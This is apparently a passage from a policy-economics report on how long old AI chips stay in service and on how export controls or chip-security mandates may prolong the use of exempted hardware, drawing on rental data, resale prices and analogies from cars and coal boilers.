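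## When owners stop using old AI chips

Few chips break, so those that leave service have usually been retired by choice. The purchase price is already spent, so the decision depends on whether the chip earns more in rent than it costs to run. The running cost is the cash the owner would save by turning the chip off. It includes electricity, cooling and repairs, but it includes space and staff only if the owner could give them up or use them for something else. A company that uses its own chips can apply the same test by replacing rent with the price it would otherwise pay for similar computing capacity.

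When power or space is short, an old chip takes up capacity that a new one could use. Keeping it is then worthwhile only if it earns more, after running costs, than a new chip in its place would earn after running costs and its purchase price. Replacing an old chip can therefore make sense even when its rent is still several times its running cost.

### How long an A100 is worth running

An A100 rents for roughly $1.30 an hour. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives October list prices of $1.35 to $1.38 at Massed Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, which is within the range Zeoli found in September. Zeoli's figure for the running cost was about $0.40. For the trend, assume that rent falls by 18% a year, which is about the rate that links the $4.10 Amazon charged in 2020 to $1.30 now. (Comparing a big cloud company's price with a small one's probably exaggerates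 the fall.)

On these assumptions the rent drops to $1.07 after one year, $0.72 after three and $0.48 after five. It reaches $0.40 after 5.9 years, in 2032, when the design will be twelve years old. In general, if R is today's rent, c the running cost and g the share by which rent falls each year:

- Years until rent equals running cost = ln(R ÷ c) ÷ −ln(1 − g)

The next table keeps the starting rent at $1.30 and varies the other two numbers.

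| Running cost per hour | Rent falls 10% a year | 18% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 17.8 years | 9.4 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| $0.40 | 11.2 years | 5.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| $0.60 | 7.3 years | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| $0.80 | 4.6 years | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The low running cost is realistic for some owners. An A100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about a kilowatt at most, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity is no more than $0.10 of the $0.40. Most of the rest goes on things like space, staff and maintenance, and an owner with a half-empty building would save little of that by switching the chip off.

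Idle time, by contrast, shortens the period in which a chip is worth running. If customers rent the chip for only 70% of the hours in a year, its average income is $0.91 an hour and it remains worth running for about four years instead of six. Even so, A100s would leave service within two years only if rents fell much faster than they have so far, or if running costs were far above Zeoli's figure.

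### When a new chip could take the slot

Nvidia's B200, launched in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts, compared with 400 for the A100. An owner with a fixed supply of power would therefore have to stop running two and a half A100s to run one B200. Together, those A100s earn $2.25 an hour after running costs.

A B200 earns much more, but the owner has to buy it first. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that Ornn, a platform for trading computing capacity, put its rent at $6.75 an hour in September 2026. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) price one at $75,000, including its share of a server, or $1.71 an hour over five years of continuous use. If running costs rise in proportion to power use, they add $1.00 an hour. That leaves the owner $4.04 an hour, so the owner should replace the A100s.

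That calculation overstates the B200's earnings, because its rent will not stay at $6.75 for five years. If both chips' rents fall by 18% a year, the B200 clears an average of $1.57 an hour over the five years and the A100s clear $1.06. Interest on the $75,000 would offset most of the difference. At 2026 prices, then, a chip launched in 2020 comes fairly close to matching the profit of one launched in 2024, although a modest change in either rent would alter the result.

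The comparison also assumes that the owner can buy a B200 and install it. New chips often need different power and cooling equipment, or a new building. They were also hard to get in 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that by spring customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. An owner who can't get a better chip has no reason to remove the old one. A shortage of new chips therefore keeps old ones in use longer, which works against the pressure to replace them when power is short.

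### The dispute over accounting lives

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips with a product cycle of two to three years over five or six years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

A company can report higher profit by assuming that its chips will last longer, even though nothing about the chips has changed. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses with a four-year life and $5,000 with an eight-year life.

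The companies had lengthened their estimates of server life from three or four years to five or six, usually in more than one step (Cooper 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). In early 2025, Amazon cut the estimated life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta extended the estimated life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years. To critics, these opposite changes showed that managers could pick whatever number suited them.

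Cooper is not persuaded, because accounting rules base an asset's useful life on how long a particular company expects to use it, and companies with similar chips can plan differently. The effect on profit is also smaller than the difference in years suggests, because a company that plans to sell its equipment early should subtract the expected sale price before spreading the cost. Suppose one company buys a $30,000 server and expects to sell it after three years for $12,000, while another expects to keep an identical server for six years until it is worthless. The first company records $6,000 a year in depreciation and the second $5,000.

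Companies that overestimate how long their equipment will last eventually have to correct the estimate. When Amazon shortened its estimate, it also recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early.

The weak step in Burry's argument is inferring a chip's lifespan from Nvidia's product cycle, because an old chip can keep earning after Nvidia starts selling a better one. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, replied that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, according to Tom's Hardware, though the A100 had been on sale for only about five and a half years at that point. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software could keep old hardware productive for longer. Both executives have an interest in saying so, but rental prices for older chips support their claims.

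Burry could still be right that the companies record too little depreciation in the early years. If a chip's rent falls by 18% a year, its owner collects about 64% of the six-year rent in the first three years. Equal yearly charges would assign only half of the cost to those years, so profits would look too high at first even if six years were the right lifespan. Cooper accepts that early depreciation may be too low but blames the accounting framework. American rules, unlike international ones, don't require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately when they have different lives.

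From July 2026, Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, according to CFO Dive. This cuts the yearly depreciation charge on a new building by 40%, but does not affect the estimated lives of the chips inside.

### Why book value doesn't predict retirement

Two companies own identical A100s that each earn $0.90 an hour after running costs. One has written its chip down to zero, while the other still values its chip at $4,000 on its books. Both would lose $0.90 an hour by switching off, so both keep going. If rents fell to $0.30 an hour, they would no longer cover running costs and both companies would stop. The second would also report a loss of up to $4,000, although it had in effect already lost that money.

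In practice, companies don't always retire equipment when its book value reaches zero. The oldest A100s still earn rent with a book value of zero, and Amazon retired equipment that still had book value. A manager might delay retiring equipment to avoid reporting a loss, or scrap it because its book value had reached zero even though it could have earned a little more, but neither would be good business.

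An accounting life gives some evidence of a company's plans, but only weak evidence of when chips leave use altogether. A company may use one figure for servers, switches and several kinds of chips, and second-hand buyers may run the chips for years after that period ends.

Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, argues that people in the dispute use different measures without saying so. Four of them are ways to value a chip, and some matter more than others to an owner deciding whether to keep it.

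| Measure | Meaning | Bearing on whether to keep the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | What the company paid, less depreciation so far | None |
| Value in use | What the chip will earn for its present owner | The owner keeps the chip if this is higher than the exit value |
| Exit value | What a buyer would pay today | The owner sells if this is higher than the value in use |
| Replacement value | What it would cost to buy the same computing capability now | Matters if a new chip could take the slot |

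Outsiders can estimate exit values only roughly, because few used AI chips are sold and prices swing with shortages and gluts. They can barely estimate value in use. Meta, for example, uses chips to rank advertisements, and nobody outside the company knows how much ad revenue to credit to a particular chip.

The fifth yardstick is maintenance spending, the amount a company has to spend to keep its competitive position. It can exceed depreciation, because a company whose rivals buy better chips may have to buy them too, even though its old ones still work.

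Rajgopal used public data to reconstruct Meta's fleet of AI chips and see how much an outsider could learn about the fleet's age. Meta is a convenient case because it has said more than its rivals about how many chips it has and doesn't rent computing power to other companies. But a fleet's age is a poor guide to how long its chips last, because most chips in a fast-growing fleet are new, regardless of how long each one runs.

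Rajgopal concludes that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove the accounting is right or the investment earns enough. It is just as important for a regulator that the chips would still exist even if Burry were right about the full $176 billion.

### Rents since 2023

H100s were scarce and expensive in 2023, and rents later fell as supply caught up. H100 rents then rose after Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which produce computing power much more cheaply, arrived in large numbers, though most people in the market had expected rents to keep falling.

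No single price series covers the whole period. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies about one-year contracts, the part of the market that responds most quickly to a shortage. Ornn publishes an hourly cloud rent, while Massed Compute's figure is a list price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of transaction prices with the median of 36 advertised prices.

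| Date | H100 rent per hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn's cloud rent (정) |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn's cloud rent (정) |
| Early October 2026 | $2.73 | List price at one company (Mills) |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions (EconoTimes) |
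| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised prices (EconoTimes) |

In the same week, advertised prices were 29% above transaction prices, so the drop between September and October may only reflect a change of measure. The rise of almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026 is more reliable because it comes from one consistent survey. Rents had not fallen by late November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports weekly gains for the H100 and its successor, the H200, and an implied rent of $9.52 for the B200.

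Contract prices have also held up. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, with some new terms running until 2028. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said in late 2025 that when one contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately found a new customer at 95% of the original price.

A100s have benefited too. In August 2026, Intrator disclosed that CoreWeave had an A100 contract running into 2029 and said that pricing for earlier generations was "at or above where it was years ago". In China, used A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000 (James 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*), although restrictions on new chips were a major cause.

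The CoreWeave contract is strong evidence that at least one customer expects to want A100s in 2029. Because that customer has promised to pay until then, the chips will probably keep running even if market rents fall below their running cost sooner. But one contract isn't enough to tell what most A100s will earn, and CoreWeave has an incentive to publicise its best cases.

### How much of the rebound comes from a shortage

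CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that the main limit on building AI data centres moved from electric power to chip production in 2026. Production couldn't keep up when demand for AI jumped, because chipmakers had cut investment and new factories take two to four years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, as did the large memory makers.

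The shortage has pushed up rents for old chips in several ways. Customers who can't get a Blackwell chip rent an H100 instead. Higher memory prices have made new servers more expensive, and SemiAnalysis describes data-centre operators delaying or abandoning projects as a result. AI companies have also renewed their leases on H100s, which would otherwise have returned to the market. Meta said it would keep some older data centres longer than planned because it could not buy new servers quickly enough.

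Shortages in the chip industry often end in a glut. Memory makers have repeatedly responded to high prices by building too many factories, and bankruptcies and mergers have cut the number of large producers from more than twenty in the 1990s to three. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three remaining memory producers, thought the memory shortage could last until 2030.

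Some of the demand may be more lasting. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open models, which anyone can download and run, support the value of older GPUs. Ornn estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. A customer who runs an open model on rented hardware can choose the chip with the lowest price per answer, which may be an old one. Ornn sells data on GPU prices, so it is not neutral, but the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on a shortage of new chips.

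H100 rents in October 2026 were about 60% above their low of a year earlier. If the shortage raised A100 rents by the same proportion, ending it would lower them from $1.30 to about $0.81. If they then fell 18% a year, an A100 would remain worth running for roughly three and a half years instead of six.

The end of the shortage could therefore lead owners to retire many chips sooner, but probably not at once. A100 rents would have to fall by almost 70% before they no longer covered a running cost of $0.40 an hour. H100 rents have more room to fall. If running cost scales with power draw, an H100 costs about $0.70 an hour to run, and even at the lowest point in 2025 it rented for $1.70.

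Forecasts of how long AI chips will stay in use deserve little confidence, whether they predict a short life or a long one. In autumn 2025 many analysts thought a six-year life for AI chips was absurd, but six months later customers could hardly find an H100 to rent.

### Old chips change hands

An owner who stops using a chip can scrap it or sell it. Suppose a data centre near a large city is short of power, and a new chip would earn $1.20 an hour in a slot where an A100 earns $0.90, so the owner replaces the A100. A company elsewhere has an empty hall and cheap hydroelectric power, so running the chip would cost it only $0.25 an hour. Its customers pay only $0.90 an hour because its service is less reliable, but that leaves $0.65, so the company buys the chip.

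When an A100's price falls and its first owner retires it, the number of working A100s stays the same. A chip goes out of use only when nobody who could get it expects to earn more from it than it costs to run. A lower resale price makes that less likely because more people can afford the chip. A regulator who counted every chip leaving a large data centre as retired would therefore overestimate how fast the exempted stock was shrinking, and would lose track of chips as they moved from a few big companies to many small buyers.

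Resale prices depend heavily on the exact model. Cao and colleagues, a group mainly from the University of Cambridge, collected second-hand prices from eBay for the V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory and the A100 with 40. They fitted each set of prices with a curve of the same form as the Weibull curve for survival:

- Price after t months = launch price × exp(−(t/τ)^β)

For the V100, the launch price was $10,000, τ was 48.3 months and β was 2.43. For the A100, the values were $12,000, 61.7 months and 4.66. Because β is above 1 for both chips, the price falls by a larger percentage each year as the chip ages. By March 2026, a V100 cost about $60, 99.4% below its launch price, and an A100 cost about $1,900, 84% below its launch price.

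The curves' near-perfect fit to past prices does not make them good forecasts. Extending the A100's curve gives a price of about $280 in March 2027 and $10 in March 2028, when CoreWeave's customer will still be paying to use A100s. The study also had no prices from the first three or four years after each launch, when large data centres were still using the chips and few reached eBay. The A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory cost about $5,800 in the same study, three times as much as the 40-gigabyte version.

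These prices look very low compared with the rents. An A100 that earned $0.90 an hour after running costs would earn back a price of $5,800 in about nine months, and $1,900 in about three. Buyers would normally bid such low prices up. The gap exists partly because a renter pays for a working server with networking and support, while a buyer on eBay gets only a chip. But it may also mean that many owners have running costs well above $0.40 an hour or can't find customers for all their hours, in which case the lower rows of the retirement table fit them better.

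### A cluster of discarded chips

Cao and colleagues also built a working system, the DumpsterCluster, from 128 second-hand V100s. They bought the chips in 2024 for about $200 each and added used processors, motherboards and network cards. The cluster cost $32,000, about the list price of a single new H100 at the time. By March 2026 an identical one would have cost $22,000, or about $170 per chip including the other parts.

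Only one of the 128 GPUs failed in a year of operation, along with five ordinary processors and two network cards. However, the researchers had tested the GPUs beforehand and thrown out the bad ones.

The hardest task was to run a version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and a V100 has room for 16. The researchers therefore split the model by layer and gave each chip as few as one of the model's 80 layers. Each chip does its part of the calculation, passes the result to the next chip and starts on the next piece of work. The chips exchange only the output of each layer, so slow connections between them matter less than they would if several chips had to share the work within a layer.

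The table compares systems running this model on tasks with long inputs. The last two columns combine hardware and electricity costs over three years.

| System | Hardware price | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens, China | Cost per million tokens, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | $600,000 | 37,045 | $0.17 | $0.18 |
| 8 H100s | $148,000 | 19,885 | $0.08 | $0.09 |
| 8 A100s (80 GB) | $46,400 | 8,642 | $0.06 | $0.07 |
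| 128 V100s | $7,680 | 1,512 | $0.12 | $0.26 |

The V100s ran at about 4% of the speed of the eight B200s, and in China their electricity cost per token (a word or part of a word) was about forty times as high. They look cheaper than the B200s in China mainly because the B200 price covers a complete system, while the V100 price covers only the chips. Counting the full $22,000 for the cluster raises the V100s' cost in China to about $0.22. For a model this large, used V100s make sense for someone who can't afford or obtain anything newer, but not for someone who just wants the cheapest tokens.

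The used A100s were the cheapest option in both countries. They cost less than a third as much as the H100s and ran more than 40% as fast. That helps explain why people still use A100s even though two newer generations have gone on sale.

The V100s did much better with a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, which fits on far fewer chips. All 128 together produced about 224,000 tokens a second, 3.6 times as many as one B200, for about a tenth of the price, counting only the V100 chips.

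Under the retirement rule, how long V100s stay in use depends heavily on which of the two models they run. With the larger model, their electricity cost about $0.20 per million tokens in the United States, while a commercial provider charged customers $0.88. If that price halved every year, it would fall below the electricity cost after about two years in the United States and nearly four in China, where the electricity cost $0.07. With the smaller model, the provider charged $0.10 and the American electricity cost $0.0014, so at the same rate of price decline V100s could cover their electricity for about six years, until they were about fifteen years old.

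## How a restriction prolongs the life of what it exempts

The rule for when to switch off an old chip takes the price of a new one as given, but a restriction can change that price. If a safeguard makes new chips more expensive, slower or less private, some buyers will prefer old ones, and owners will keep chips they would otherwise have retired.

### From dearer new goods to longer-lived old ones

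This is the Gruenspecht effect, named after Howard Gruenspecht, who analysed it for American cars in 1982. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) gives Gruenspecht's rule that an owner scraps a broken car when the repair would cost more than it would add to the car's value.

Suppose a broken car would fetch $2,000 once repaired and $300 as scrap. The repair adds $1,700, so if it costs $1,800, the owner scraps the car. Now a pollution rule that applies only to new cars adds $1,000 to their price. Some buyers switch to used cars, and used prices rise by $200. The repair now adds $1,900, so the owner pays for it and the old car stays on the road.

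Stavins also describes a general model of machines that need more upkeep as they age. Suppose a new machine costs $100, and its annual upkeep starts at zero and rises by $2 each year. Competition pushes revenue down until it just covers a machine's price and upkeep, which here (ignoring interest) means $20 a year. Owners run each machine until its annual upkeep reaches $20, at age ten. If a rule raises the price of a new machine to $121, nobody buys one until revenue has risen to $22 a year, and machines then last eleven years. So a 21% increase in the price of new machines makes old ones last 10% longer.

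The effect is large only if owners scrap far fewer old items when those items are worth more. If most old items broke beyond repair, a higher price would save few of them. Buyers must also be willing to take an old item in place of a new one, or the price of old items will barely rise. Stavins adds that the problem is worst for goods that deteriorate and become obsolete slowly, such as power plants and buildings.

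Gruenspecht applied the idea to the stricter emission standards for new cars in 1981. He estimated that they would cut new car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Because people would keep older, dirtier cars, total carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1% higher over the first four years than without the stricter standards, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions would fall from the start. After six years all three would be lower, and by 1990 hydrocarbon emissions would be 15% lower.

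The rule benefits owners of exempted goods by raising the value of what they have and burdening anyone who wants to compete with them. Stavins thinks this partly explains why such exemptions are so common. Existing firms can lobby for them, while the firms that would have to build new plants may not exist yet.

### Coal boilers that lasted longer than Congress expected

In 1977 Congress set stricter rules for large new sources of air pollution, under a programme called New Source Review. In effect, new coal boilers at power stations needed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, but existing boilers were exempt. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run.

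Lawmakers expected the exemption to fade because they thought plants lasted about 30 years. But *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, a loss of about 2.2% a year. Their survival doesn't prove that the exemption kept them running, since lawmakers may have misjudged how long boilers last.

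To separate the two explanations, Bialek and colleagues assembled records of 1,238 boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017. During those years, 542 of the boilers retired. They compared exempt boilers with those subject to the programme, allowing for differences in age, size, location, electricity demand, fuel prices and other sulphur rules. Boilers of similar age could face different rules, which helped the comparison, because the programme reached large power-station boilers in 1978 but small industrial ones only in 1989.

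| | 2022 draft | Published version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in an exempt boiler's yearly chance of retiring | 1.5 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points |
| Extra hours of operation a year | about 790 | about 1,150 |
| Highest estimate of yearly damage from the extra sulphur dioxide | $65 billion | $2.5 billion |

The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), describes the 2.4 points as a 60% reduction, which implies a fall from about 4% a year to 1.6%. At those rates, 62 of every 100 exempt boilers would survive thirty years, compared with 29 without the exemption. Both versions find that exempt boilers lasted longer and ran more, but the estimated effects changed a good deal between versions, and the damage estimate fell by a factor of 26.

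The extra 1,150 hours are about 13% of a year. A restriction can therefore increase the use of an exempted stock even if the number of items stays the same. It could similarly increase the use of old chips that now sit idle for part of the day.

Exempt boilers are older by design, and before adjustment they ran less and retired more often than the others, so the estimated effect of the exemption depends on how well the adjustments work. Too few boilers built close to the cut-off date had retired to compare survival reliably among those alone. Bialek and colleagues also had to use incomplete records to work out which boilers were exempt, and a stricter definition of exempt boilers gave smaller effects. But if newer boilers were better in ways the data don't capture, the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

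The effect was weaker in states with their own strict sulphur rules, where exempt boilers had less of an advantage. After about 2010, when natural gas became cheap and regulators announced new environmental rules, the extra hours were no longer statistically significant. An exemption provides less of an advantage when a better alternative becomes available, which could be important for chips.

### Measuring how car owners respond to prices

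The size of the effect depends on how much scrapping falls when used items gain value. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem estimated this for American cars, using registrations and used-car prices from 1999 to 2009.

A simple comparison of used-car prices and scrap rates would be misleading, because each affects the other. If mechanics' wages rise, for instance, repairs cost more, so owners scrap more cars, and the resulting shortage pushes up used prices. Prices and scrapping then rise together, which hides the tendency of high prices to discourage scrapping.

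Jacobsen and van Benthem avoided this problem by using changes in the price of petrol. When petrol rose by $1 a gallon, the most fuel-efficient quarter of used cars gained about $1,400 in value relative to the least efficient quarter. Petrol prices don't change the cost of mending a gearbox, so any resulting change in scrapping should come from the change in the cars' value. Scrapping of the efficient cars fell by 16% relative to the inefficient ones.

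They used such changes to estimate a scrap elasticity of about −0.7, meaning that a 10% rise in a car's value lowers its chance of being scrapped by about 7%. For a fifteen-year-old car, the yearly chance would fall from 10.3% to about 9.6%.

They then used this elasticity to simulate stricter American fuel-economy standards. New cars became more expensive, used cars gained value, and owners kept older, less efficient cars for longer. As a result, 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings disappeared. In the main case, drivers saved 6.2 billion gallons by 2025 instead of 7.1 billion.

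With an elasticity of −0.5 the loss was 10%, and with −1.0 it was 17%. Halving buyers' willingness to switch between new and used cars had an even larger effect, cutting the loss to 6.6%. The lost savings are simulated, although the elasticity comes from real behaviour.

### What a hardware mandate would cost, and whom

No hardware mandate for AI chips has taken effect, so nobody has measured how one changes the working lives of old chips. The estimates for boilers and cars show that the mechanism is real, but their numbers don't transfer directly to chips. AI chips rarely break, so owners more often decide whether to replace a working chip than whether to repair a broken one.

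The cost of a mandate depends first on what it requires. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised Chip Security Act covering exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) explains that the bill would accept security measures in software, firmware or hardware, or physical measures such as periodic inspections. If the government chose inspections, new chips could be identical to old ones, so buyers would have little reason to prefer an old chip for its design.

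The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia already offers customers software that monitors their chips across data centres. On 1 December 2026 it said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). That suggests the company thinks some form of location check is practical.

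The burden would also vary enormously between buyers, even if every chip carried the same feature.

| Feature | Who would lose little | Who could lose a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A cloud company that keeps its chips where it said it would | A smuggler, or a buyer who wants to keep a data centre secret |
| Bandwidth bottlenecking | A firm running models that fit on a few chips | A firm training a large model on thousands of chips |
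| Offline licensing | A firm that trusts whoever issues the permits | A foreign government or company that fears losing them |

A mandate could therefore leave the average price of old chips almost unchanged while making them very valuable to a few buyers. Suppose a cloud company values an old chip at $5,000, and a buyer who wants to avoid licensing would pay $8,000. The company can sell the old chip and buy a governed one. Old chips would then move to the people with the strongest reason to avoid the rule, who would probably also keep them the longest.

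The wording of an exemption can limit sales of the equipment it covers. Under the Chip Security Act, for example, a chip in a foreign country could lose its exemption when its owner sold it. Similarly, under New Source Review, a boiler could lose its exemption if its owner modified it substantially. Stavins argues that this discouraged owners from making old plants more efficient. A condition on resale would lower the price owners could get for their chips, but might also encourage them to keep running the chips.

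### How much delay fast progress leaves

The best argument against a large Gruenspecht effect for chips is that chips improve quickly. A buyer who avoids a new chip because of a 10% surcharge may find next year's model good enough to buy despite the surcharge.

The earlier formula for how long a chip is worth running can test this. Suppose a mandate raises the cost of new computing by a share m, old chips' rents rise by the same proportion, and rents go on falling by a share g each year. Then:

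- Extra years in use = ln(1 + m) ÷ −ln(1 − g)

The starting rent and the running cost cancel out. The table uses two annual rates of decline in rent: 18%, as assumed earlier for the A100, and 33%, which would apply if rents followed Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves by 49% a year.

| Rise in the cost of new computing | Extra life if rents fall 18% a year | Extra life if rents fall 33% a year |
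|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 10% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 25% | 13 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 100% | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |

These figures are probably too high, because part of a chip's rent pays for electricity and buildings, which a mandate wouldn't make more expensive. So unless a mandate is very costly, it should delay chip retirement by months rather than years for an ordinary buyer. Coal boilers improved far more slowly than chips. If the cost of a new boiler fell by 1% a year, offsetting a 25% surcharge would take 22 years.

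Where power is short, a small surcharge can still determine whether an owner replaces a chip. In the earlier example, a B200 earned $1.57 an hour over five years after all costs except interest, while the two and a half A100s it would displace earned $1.06. Interest at 8% would take about $0.34 of the $0.51 difference, and a mandate that added 10% to the B200's price would take the remaining $0.17. The owner might then keep the A100s until a better chip became available.

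For many other chips, a mandate would not change this decision. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 1.4 of them use as much power as a B200. At the September 2026 rents that 정 reports, and with the same assumptions, those H100s would clear about $1.97 an hour. Their owner would have no reason to replace them with a B200 even without a mandate.

A mandate could leave many more exempted chips in use even if it hardly changed their share of the total. In the earlier case of 20 million exempted H100-equivalents, owners retired 10% a year and 14.6 million remained after three years. If a mandate reduced those retirements by 60%, as the exemption did for coal boilers, 17.7 million would remain. Their share would be only one percentage point higher, but the extra 3.1 million H100-equivalents are nearly twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

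### Buyers who cannot get new chips

Better chips make an old one obsolete only for people who can buy or rent them. For a buyer who can't, the alternative to the old chip is a weaker substitute or nothing, so the old chip's economic life is longer than it would be at a large cloud company. A ban can also make the old items much more valuable, as happened with American machine guns registered before a 1986 ban on new ones.

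The best evidence on chips comes from China. The United States banned sales of the A100 and H100 there in 2022 and has changed its restrictions several times since. These export controls stop many buyers from getting new chips at all, so their effects should be much larger than those of a mandate that only adds a feature.

By July 2025 about a dozen small Chinese firms were repairing Nvidia's AI chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One firm repaired up to 500 chips a month, charged $1,400 to $2,800 for each, and had a test room that could hold 256 servers. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces faulty chips under warranty, but it can't legally replace restricted chips in China.

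Gruenspecht's scrapping rule explains why this business exists. In March 2026 a used A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory cost about $1,900 on eBay, so an expensive repair would not have been worthwhile for a buyer there. In China, A100 servers were selling for up to $82,000 by June. These servers usually hold eight chips, so that price works out to about $10,000 per chip, including its share of the other parts, which makes even a $2,800 repair well worthwhile.

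People in the industry told BNN Bloomberg that an Nvidia chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, and that failures were rising among chips that had run day and night for years. Repairers see only the chips that go wrong, so this is poor evidence of the overall failure rate. But it suggests some faults that would end a chip's life elsewhere are worth fixing in China.

James links the tripling of these server prices to a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze, and reports that buyers were also converting gaming GPUs for AI work. When fewer new chips came in, old ones became more valuable, as the Gruenspecht effect predicts.

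Chips were scarce everywhere in 2026, so the restrictions explain only part of the rise in A100 server prices in China. H100 rents outside China rose by about 60% in the year to October. If A100 server prices in China would have risen that much anyway, the restrictions nearly doubled them on top of that. This estimate is rough because it compares server prices with rents for a different chip. If the restrictions raised A100 rents in China by the same proportion, and rents then fell by 18% a year, the chips would be worth running for about three years longer.

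There is some evidence from use as well as prices. In August 2026 Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, said that A100s bought in 2020 and V100s bought in 2018 were still running at full capacity, according to Webull. The A100s are weak evidence, since Amazon hadn't retired its A100 servers either. The V100s are stronger evidence, because Microsoft's Azure had withdrawn its main V100 machines almost a year earlier. Still, a single company's choice could have many explanations, and Xu was trying to persuade investors that AI hardware pays off. According to DIGITIMES, Alibaba had also said in May that replacement costs had doubled in a year, which would give any owner a reason to keep old chips.

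Nvidia computing became harder for Chinese companies to get in late 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes shortages in both their main sources of it, renting abroad and buying products that complied with the export rules. The black-market price of a rack of B300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips, reached $2.8 million. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

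The market outside China may have been loosening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late November, although some rental indexes were still rising. If the surplus lasts, cloud companies with access to cheap new chips will retire old ones sooner, while buyers in China will have less reason to do so. Old chips would then be worth more in China than elsewhere, which would reward smuggling them in.

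How long old Nvidia chips stay useful in China also depends on Chinese chipmakers. In January 2026 Alibaba launched the Zhenwu 810E, which Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip to Rival Nvidia's China Offerings* (2026) places between Nvidia's A800 and H20. The A800 is a version of the A100, a 2020 design, with slower connections between chips to comply with earlier export rules. The A100 was therefore much less out of date for a buyer whose best alternative was the Alibaba chip than for a buyer who could get a B200.

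That may change quickly. By May, Alibaba had shipped 560,000 Zhenwu chips and announced a successor with three times the performance, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. If Chinese companies can buy enough of these, they will have a reason to retire their A100s even if the American restrictions stay in place.

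## What an old AI chip can still do

When a company in China repairs an A100 because it can't buy anything better, the repaired chip calculates as fast as it did in 2020. Whether that matters to a regulator depends on the purpose of the restriction.

If a restriction is meant to influence who leads in AI, an old chip matters less each year because its owner is competing with people who have newer ones. But a government may instead want to stop anyone from training or running a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen. That threshold is absolute, like the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, so other people's newer chips don't make it harder for the owner of old chips to reach.

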